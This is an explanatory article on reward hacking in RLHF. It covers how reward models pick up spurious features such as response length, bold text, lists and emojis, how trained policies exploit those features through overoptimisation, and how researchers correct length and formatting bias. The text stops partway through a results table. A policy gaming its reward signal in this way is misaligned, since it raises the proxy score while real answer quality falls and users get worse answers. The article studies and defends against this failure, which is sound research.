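# Spurious correlations in reward models, and whether harder-to-fool rewards reduce reward hacking

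## How reward models are trained and how a policy can fool one

Companies that build chat assistants first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it so that people like its answers, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or AI models in their place, compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then shifts the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

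The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is how good an answer really is. Designers can measure the true reward only in part. Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or fails to rise. A common cause is a spurious feature, a property such as length, bold text or a confident tone that correlates with quality in the training data but does not itself make an answer better.

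The concern that a policy could fool its reward function predates chat assistants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learner as the adversary of its own reward function and suggested that a reward function able to explore and respond "might be much more difficult to fool". OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent in a boat-racing game that outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race, by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets.

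The 2016 suggestion is based on the general principle that a policy has fewer ways to hack a reward signal that is harder to fool. Whether this is right depends on how reward models come to make mistakes and how a policy exploits the ones it finds.

### From comparisons to scores

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released about 65,000 of these comparisons. The labels were noisy even though the researchers trained the labellers and answered their questions. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

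To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that they have already tuned for the task and add one linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

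Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over the data. The loss is small when the preferred answer has a comfortable lead and large when the reward model has the order wrong.

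The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every answer's score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the policy that results from training either. This ambiguity is harmless, but the labels create a more serious one because they record which answer won but not why.

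### Training a policy against the score

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned.

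The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's score over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and takes a great deal of computation to estimate, so developers approach the best policy by sampling answers and adjusting the policy step by step. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that Z(x) cancels and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model, though a reward is still implicit in the policy.

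Because of the exponential, a small scoring error can cause substantial reward hacking. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point. After training, the higher-scoring answer is about 7 times as likely as the other if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. Training favors that answer just as strongly if the extra point was a scoring error. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

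Best-of-n is a simpler kind of optimisation that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated this expression as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as is normal with long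 text.

### Why reward models learn spurious features

Many spurious features carry some information about quality. A longer answer, for example, often covers more of the question. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a feature gains weight, in a simplified setting where the score is a weighted sum of features. The first is direct: winning answers have more of the feature on average, so the feature predicts the winner by itself. In the second, which the paper calls leakage, differences in the feature correlate with differences in real quality, and the feature gains predictive power from that correlation. Both depend only on the distribution the comparisons are drawn from, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong weights.

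Moya and colleagues add ties to the training comparisons. These are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, with the winner chosen at random so that the feature doesn't predict which answer wins. Training on ties reduced reliance on the feature in both the simplified setting and large language models.

Spurious features are also easy to detect. A model can count list items without understanding the question, but it can't check an argument that way. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reviews research on neural networks' general tendency to rely on easily detected features, including 2020 work by Shah and colleagues, who traced it to a bias toward the simplest function that fits the training data. The standard reward model design, which adds a scoring layer to a language model, may strengthen this tendency. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for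 Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the language model already encodes attributes irrelevant to preference, and that the added layer can inherit and amplify them.

Such cues appear even in the data used to test reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) introduces an automatic search for surface features that predict labels and applies it to the benchmark RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, the ten strongest predictors were mostly length and formatting features, and only one was a word or phrase. In another subset, none of the 95 candidate features reliably predicted the labels. Where such features do predict labels, a reward model can get part of its benchmark score from cues unrelated to quality.

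The cues also occur together. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting patterns, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the cues that reward models pick up, and one answer can easily have all of them. It is then hard to tell from the comparisons which cue the labellers responded to. If a developer removes the weight on one cue, the policy can still find the others.

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. If the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a reward that counts words ranks the pairs as accurately as one that measures quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes this problem to limited data, which cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. Limited data is part of the problem, but a larger sample will not separate them either if longer answers are still always better in the new data.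 Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features and noisy labels both make training more likely to produce a wrong reward. Optimising such a reward tended to move the policy away from the reward's training data, towards behaviour with high predicted reward but low true reward.

### An illustration with two features

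The numbers in this example are invented; the calculation follows a Gaussian model that Lamparth and colleagues use. Suppose that every answer has a quality q and a length ℓ. Under the starting policy the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and unit variance. Labellers had a mild taste for long answers, so the reward model learned

r = 0.8q + 0.4ℓ

Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves each average by its weight in the reward divided by β and leaves the spread unchanged. With β = 0.5, average quality rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and average length by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, (1.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.6 nats, which is roughly the bound for best-of-n with n = 12 or 13.

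If length is harmless and the true reward is q, the policy has improved by 1.6. With no weight on length, moving the same 1.6 nats would have raised quality by about 1.79. The spurious weight therefore made the policy's improvement less efficient, but nobody would call this hacking.

Now suppose answers get worse the further their length is from the usual length, so the true reward is q − ℓ². The reward model is the same as before, and only β changes from row to row.

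| β | KL (nats) | Quality shift | Length shift | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −8.0 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks at β = 0.4 and then falls. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation, after *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The damage from a spurious weight therefore depends on both the weight and how strongly training optimises the proxy reward.

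If quality (q) and length have a correlation of 0.5 under the starting policy, a reward of 0.8q lengthens answers by 0.8 at β = 0.5, even though it gives length no weight, because better answers tend to be longer. Longer answers after training are therefore not enough to show that a policy is exploiting a flawed reward.

### When a proxy counts as hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

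Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one choice of rooms above another, the owner values that choice at least as much. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

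Unhackability is a very strict condition. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously in every direction, as they can when a policy is a set of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Less trivial unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards can prevent hacking in practice only by restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation. The KL penalty is one way to limit the optimisation.

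Skalse and colleagues stress that a proxy that is hackable under this definition is far from certain to be hacked. In the two-feature example, let the true reward be q again, and take a policy whose answers are one unit better and three units shorter than the starting policy's. Its true reward is 1 higher and its proxy reward is 0.4 lower, so the proxy is hackable. Yet training from the starting policy raised quality at every value of β. A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, fits this case better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

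Almost every imperfect reward model is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, so the label can't distinguish good reward models from bad ones. "Harder to fool" therefore has to be a matter of degree, and there is more than one way to measure it.

### Two forms of the principle

The weak form of the principle is that a harder-to-fool reward has fewer exploitable answers, meaning answers it scores far above their true worth. This is close to true by definition. The strong form adds that a policy trained against such a reward is therefore better. That is a prediction about the outcome of training, and it can be false even when the weak form is true.

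One reason is that training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, so the size of the remaining errors can matter more than their number. For example, suppose two reward models score every answer equally apart from their mistakes. Model A gives one answer in 100 an undeserved bonus of one point, while model B gives one answer in 10,000 an undeserved bonus of five points. By the count of exploitable answers, B is a hundred times harder to fool. But with β = 0.5, the policy trained against B gives an overrated answer about 69% of the time, compared with about 7% for the policy trained against A.

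The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which answers they affect. Researchers normally test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution, but the trained policy produces its own answers, the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on the audit distribution can completely fail to distinguish good training outcomes from bad ones. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. On the audit answers, a correction for one spurious feature looks the same in all four cases, even to an evaluator who knows each answer's true reward. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case. In the second, it succeeds but pushes the policy toward a different spurious feature. In the third, that push lowers the true reward, and in the fourth, the correction overshoots and makes the policy worse. The construction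 is artificial, but they also cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on the benchmark RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

A reward can also be hard to fool because it conveys little information. A constant reward is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but a policy learns nothing from it. A reward model that scores so conservatively that it barely separates a good answer from an excellent one would be a less extreme case.

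A reward model that withstands a weak policy or a small number of samples may fail against a stronger policy or a longer search. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed an active reward function, which would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. It also proposed combining several rewards, but warned that some bad behaviours might fool all of them.

To test the strong form, evaluators therefore have to train a policy against the reward, or at least apply best-of-n, and then judge the resulting answers by a measure that the optimisation did not use. A benchmark score for the reward model cannot replace this test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing policies trained with and without a correction is enough to distinguish their four outcomes, if the evaluator can measure the true reward and tracks every spurious feature that might have changed.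 With real language models, evaluators can only partly meet either condition.

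## Response length as a stand-in for quality

Length is easier to study than most spurious features because a program can count it. Researchers have measured its influence on labels, reward models and trained policies, and several groups have trained policies against both an ordinary reward model and one corrected for length. A longer answer is sometimes better, however, so a correction that removes all influence of length can also remove part of the true reward.

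### First observations in summarisation

Stiennon and colleagues expected length to distort their results, so they kept only Reddit posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their policies still learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones by about 5%, though people still preferred the largest policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Differences in length also explained about a third of that policy's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

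The larger of the researchers' two reward models favoured length more than people did. Labellers improved summaries with minimal edits, and the researchers checked how often the model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, a drop more than twice as large for the model.

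At first, researchers dealt with length by changing how they compared answers. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers treated each summary's length as its "budget" and chose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared AI feedback with human feedback, instead used a regression to adjust the win rates for length afterwards. The paper calls this adjustment imperfect because it is correct only if the regression accurately estimates how length affects human preference.

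### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions with pairs of answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers but was instructed to make one of them worse, such as an unhelpful one, so nobody had to label which was better.

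To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. They averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers, and divided by the total gain in reward. If training only made answers longer, without raising the average reward within any band, the result would be zero.

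They also trained policies with no learned reward model at all. The reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length, whatever its content. The win rates below are against the starting policy.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training on the learned reward | Share of reward gain unrelated to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
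|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Almost none of the reward gain on WebGPT came from higher reward-model scores for answers of the same length. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands, so those estimates are less certain. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty. The share of the gain unrelated to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The Stack figure may be high partly because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

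The win rates need more caution because the judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models, which Singhal and colleagues warn may themselves favour long answers. Such a bias would inflate the win rates of both kinds of training. One of their baselines, which keeps the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, helps to check this. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern, so on those two datasets the judges were not just picking the longer answer. On Stack the longest of eight won 57%, nearly as much as either trained policy, so the judges' preference for length could account for most of the improvement there.

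Rewarding length alone surprisingly improved answers, and Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the reason. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting policy and therefore heavily penalized, so the easiest way to write more may be to add description. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's answers grew longer, but its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The learned reward model did little better than the length-only reward on WebGPT, where its answers were almost twice as long and its win rate was two percentage points higher.

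The datasets were not heavily skewed toward longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. To find out why reward models relied on length much more than these figures would suggest, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. The reward model never became confident about most pairs. The pairs it did score confidently mostly followed the length rule, and so did most of its confident mistakes. It may therefore have learned to rely on length from a fairly small number of easy pairs, and learned little from the many hard ones.

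A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate on the same data. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

### Balancing the data, and what it cost

The most direct fix is to balance the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. They then measured the correlation between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

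On WebGPT, balancing cut this correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a reward model is difficult to fool with long answers mainly because its scores carry little information. Part of the lost accuracy was not worth keeping, because it came from matching the test labels' own bias towards longer answers, and part may be due to training on fewer pairs.

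The results on Stack were better. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained against the balanced reward still beat the policy trained against the ordinary reward in 57% of comparisons, with answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the policy trained against the balanced reward won only 44% of comparisons.

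The correlation may have remained on RLCD because the reward model kept a bias that balancing cannot remove. For example, the model may rely on other features that also tend to appear in long answers. Or the better answers may really have been longer, in which case even a perfect reward would correlate with length. The correlation alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Another change to the data worked about as well without targeting length. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer that had lost its original comparison was preferred to an answer to a different question. The reward model could get these pairs right only by checking whether an answer was on topic. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. The policy trained on this reward performed about as well as the ordinary policy, and its answers were 139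 tokens long instead of 230. Policies trained the same way won 58% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on Stack but only 44% on RLCD.

Changes to the reinforcement learning stage were less successful. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, discarding long answers and rescaling the reward. Answers still grew longer than the starting policy's in every run that worked, and with some of these changes the reward did not rise.

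Lamparth and colleagues read the published results on balancing as consistent with overcorrection. They cannot rule out bias substitution, where optimisation moves to another spurious feature, because the experiments measured no feature other than length.

### Taking length out of the score

Later methods try to keep the information in the comparisons and remove only the part of the score that depends on length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together to predict the labels from their combined output. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the other had 560 million. The smaller model also had a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. Its size and these training choices made it likely to learn crude patterns such as length and little else. After training, they discarded the smaller model and used the main one as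 the reward.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put the separation inside a single reward model. It has two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation of an answer. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the human comparisons in the usual way, while also minimising

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L) + |W_Q · W_L|

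where L is the number of tokens, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The first two terms are lowest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q has no correlation with it. The last term makes the heads use different directions in the representation. The length head can then account for the labellers' taste for long answers, so the quality head doesn't have to. Developers throw the length head away before they train the policy.

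On about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, this repair brought the correlation with length to −0.03 and lowered accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people had preferred the longer answer. It rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one, so the repaired reward model was still wrong more often than right on those comparisons.

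Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and used GPT-4 to compare the best ones at each answer length. Policies trained with the quality head beat those trained with an ordinary reward model at lengths of 210 tokens and above, even though the ordinary ones had more tuning and could use an explicit length penalty. Eight students then compared answers from policies matched for average length. They preferred the quality head's policies at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin at greater lengths. This is good evidence for the strong form of the principle, because matching on length removes most of the advantage that a policy could get from a judge's preference for longer answers.

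Both of these methods require training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one. They assume that each score is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of answers of about that length, using a regression that gives closer lengths more weight. They then subtract from each score the estimated bias for that answer's length. Correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

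Across 33 reward models, calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 percentage points, and the worst-affected model lost about one point. Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. They measured the results by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers and a regression removes the estimated effect of length. With Llama 3 8B and one of the two reward models, calibration raised this win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. The average answer shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867, slightly below its length before DPO. The other three combinations of policy and reward model improved too.

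A fixed penalty per character reached 50.0% in the same test, so a simple method achieved most of that gain. The fixed penalty was less dependable elsewhere, because reward models use different scales and one penalty cannot suit them all. Training with DPO also lowered the average score on eight other benchmarks in all four combinations, and calibration recovered only part of the loss.

A fixed penalty per token also works only if each extra token raises the score by the same undeserved amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from the token count alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. A penalty set to match the steep part would therefore subtract too much from long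 answers, because tokens beyond that point add little or nothing to the score.

Zhao and colleagues use the curve while the reward model is still learning. Training alternates every eight steps between two phases. In one, the small network learns to predict the reward model's scores. In the other, the reward model learns from the comparisons, with a penalty if its scores correlate with the network's predictions. Because the network takes only length as input, any part of the scores it can predict must be related to length.

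With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues point out that the longer answer won in 58% of their test pairs, so a reward model can raise its overall accuracy by favouring longer answers. A small drop in overall accuracy after correcting for length bias therefore doesn't show that the reward model has become worse.

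The repaired reward model produced better policies. Choosing the best of eight answers with it gave a length-controlled win rate of 72.6% against the starting model, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary reward model and 71.4% for ODIN. With DPO, the figures were 62.2%, 58.6% and 58.9%. The DPO policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its win rate without the length correction also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%. This last comparison doesn't depend on the regression being right, and a judge that favours long answers would have put the repaired policy at a disadvantage.

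### Pairs that change one thing at a time

All these methods estimate the effect of length from answers in which length and content vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change either the length or the content. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for instance by adding or cutting filler and repetition. Others kept roughly the same length but made the content worse, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

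Rewrites that keep an answer's meaning can test for length bias. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but switches to B once A is shortened without losing content, its original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues called a pair of answers biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, and 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs met this condition. They had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the share among all comparisons would probably be lower.

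For each biased pair, they added the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also added pairs in which an answer beats a degraded version of itself of equal length, for a total of about 412,000 training pairs. The label for B comes from a reference reward model, not from people; the model scored B above the shortened A once the difference in length was gone. If that model has other biases, the new data will contain them too.

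The policy trained on the resulting reward had a length-controlled win rate of 37.18%, against 18.97% for the policy trained on the original reward model. Its answers were a little over half as long, and its uncorrected win rate was also higher, at 32.6% against 28.5%. ODIN, which Kim and colleagues retrained on the same 3-billion-parameter base model, reached 12.2%.

Even after the repair, the reward model was only about as accurate as random guessing, which would score about 50%. Its average on the first version of RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. On human comparisons in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it no longer systematically picked the wrong answer but was still close to chance. The policy nevertheless improved a great deal. One explanation is that training amplifies a consistent error in one direction, whereas errors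 in many directions partly cancel out.

### When a longer answer is better

Most of these repairs try to eliminate the correlation between reward and length, but Zhao and colleagues concede that the right correlation may not be zero. People often prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a brief, vague one, and some users explicitly ask for detail. The correlation also depends on what labellers are judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its correlation with length was about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is rarely harmful.

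The calibration method assumes that the average true score is the same at every length. If longer answers are in fact better on average, it subtracts real quality. In the earlier example with two features, suppose quality q and length ℓ have a correlation of 0.5, and a flawless reward model gives the score 0.8q. The average score of answers with length ℓ is then 0.4ℓ, so calibration turns the reward into 0.8q − 0.4ℓ. Of two equally good answers, this reward gives the shorter one a higher score. With β = 0.5, the policy trained against it gains 1.2 in quality and its average length stays the same. The original reward would have raised quality by 1.6 and length by 0.8. A quality head that has no correlation with length leads to the same result as calibration. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that removes only part of the estimated bias, but the developer has to decide how large that part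 should be.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some leading reward models now penalise verbosity. Its target is a reward model whose scores do not depend on length when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes the model prefer a wrong answer. Mathematics questions suit this test because a correct solution can be shortened or padded and remain correct. The test is harder to apply to open-ended questions, where extra sentences usually add some content.

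Another response is to let the value of length depend on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request for a simple explanation of some topic, where people tend to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer will do. Their reward model, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but it keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt x and produces a weight w(x), and the final score is

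r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) × r_L(x, y)

The policy can still gain from writing more, but only on prompts where the training data suggest that people value it.

Bu and colleagues compared this design with balancing and ODIN on the WebGPT data, using Vicuna-7B as the base model. They split the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. Comparisons not counted there were ties.

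| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Average tokens after training | Wins and losses against ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

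Compared with the ordinary reward model, balancing and ODIN made far fewer errors on the length-neutral pairs but more than twice as many on the length-sensitive ones, and neither produced a better policy. ALBM improved less on the length-neutral pairs but lost less accuracy on the length-sensitive ones. Its policy beat the ordinary model's policy with shorter answers, so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain that lead. Such a preference could explain part of ALBM's advantage over balancing and ODIN, whose policies wrote even shorter answers.

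The data do not fully justify the names of the two groups. Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by whether the preferred or the rejected answer was longer, without independently judging what each question needed. A labeller who preferred long answers regardless of the question would also produce many "length-sensitive" pairs. A separate test on questions about academia, cooking, baking and law provides better evidence. The influence of length on ALBM's choices varied between these subjects in roughly the same way as the correlation between length and human ratings. But this shows only that the reward model matched people's taste for length in each subject, and that taste may be mistaken.

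## Formatting bias: adding it to a reward model and training it out

Formatting allows a cleaner test than length because a program can remove bolding without changing any words, while it is hard to shorten an answer without losing content. If two answers differ only in format and a reward model consistently scores one higher, the format must be the cause.

### Which formats people and models favour

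In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first compared winning and losing answers in four preference datasets. One contains about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In that dataset, the winning answers had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and more often opened with a phrase such as "Sure". GPT-4's choices generally showed the same preferences more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people's choices did not. These counts don't prove that formatting influenced the choices, because models that write better answers may also format them more.

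The researchers tested this directly by removing a format from answers that contained it, then asking judges and reward models to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often the formatted version won, with ties counted as half a win. The last four rows are reward models or critics built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
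|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately before combining them, was almost neutral on lists and emojis but still chose bold text nearly every time. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove several other biases. That training weakened its preference for bold but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

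Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal result. This assumes that formatting adds nothing, which is debatable for lists because numbered steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph. But formatting can outweigh content. In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers added bold text to the less rigorous calculation, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

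### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues then created the bias on purpose. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair containing the format under study. Next, they added a few pairs in which an answer with the format is preferred to the same answer without it.

When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and a share of only 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. With only 200 test pairs, chance can move these rates by about seven points either way, so 57.5% is weak evidence of an initial bias toward bold, but the increases are far too large to be noise.

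The added pairs are so effective because their two answers have the same content. The reward model can lower its loss on them only by giving weight to the format. The filtered data contain no rejected answers with formatting, so nothing in them reduces that weight.

### How policies exploited it

The policy picked up the bias under every optimisation method Zhang and colleagues tried. They biased one reward model toward both bold text and lists by including 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs in its training data, then used it for best-of-n sampling from a Llama 3 chat model. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting also increased when they used the reward model trained only on filtered data.

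For the next experiment, they started with a policy that rarely used bold text. They trained it separately with DPO on 60,000 prompts at once, with DPO in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the three-round version, the updated policy wrote new answers for each round and the reward model scored them.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
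|---|---|---|---|---|
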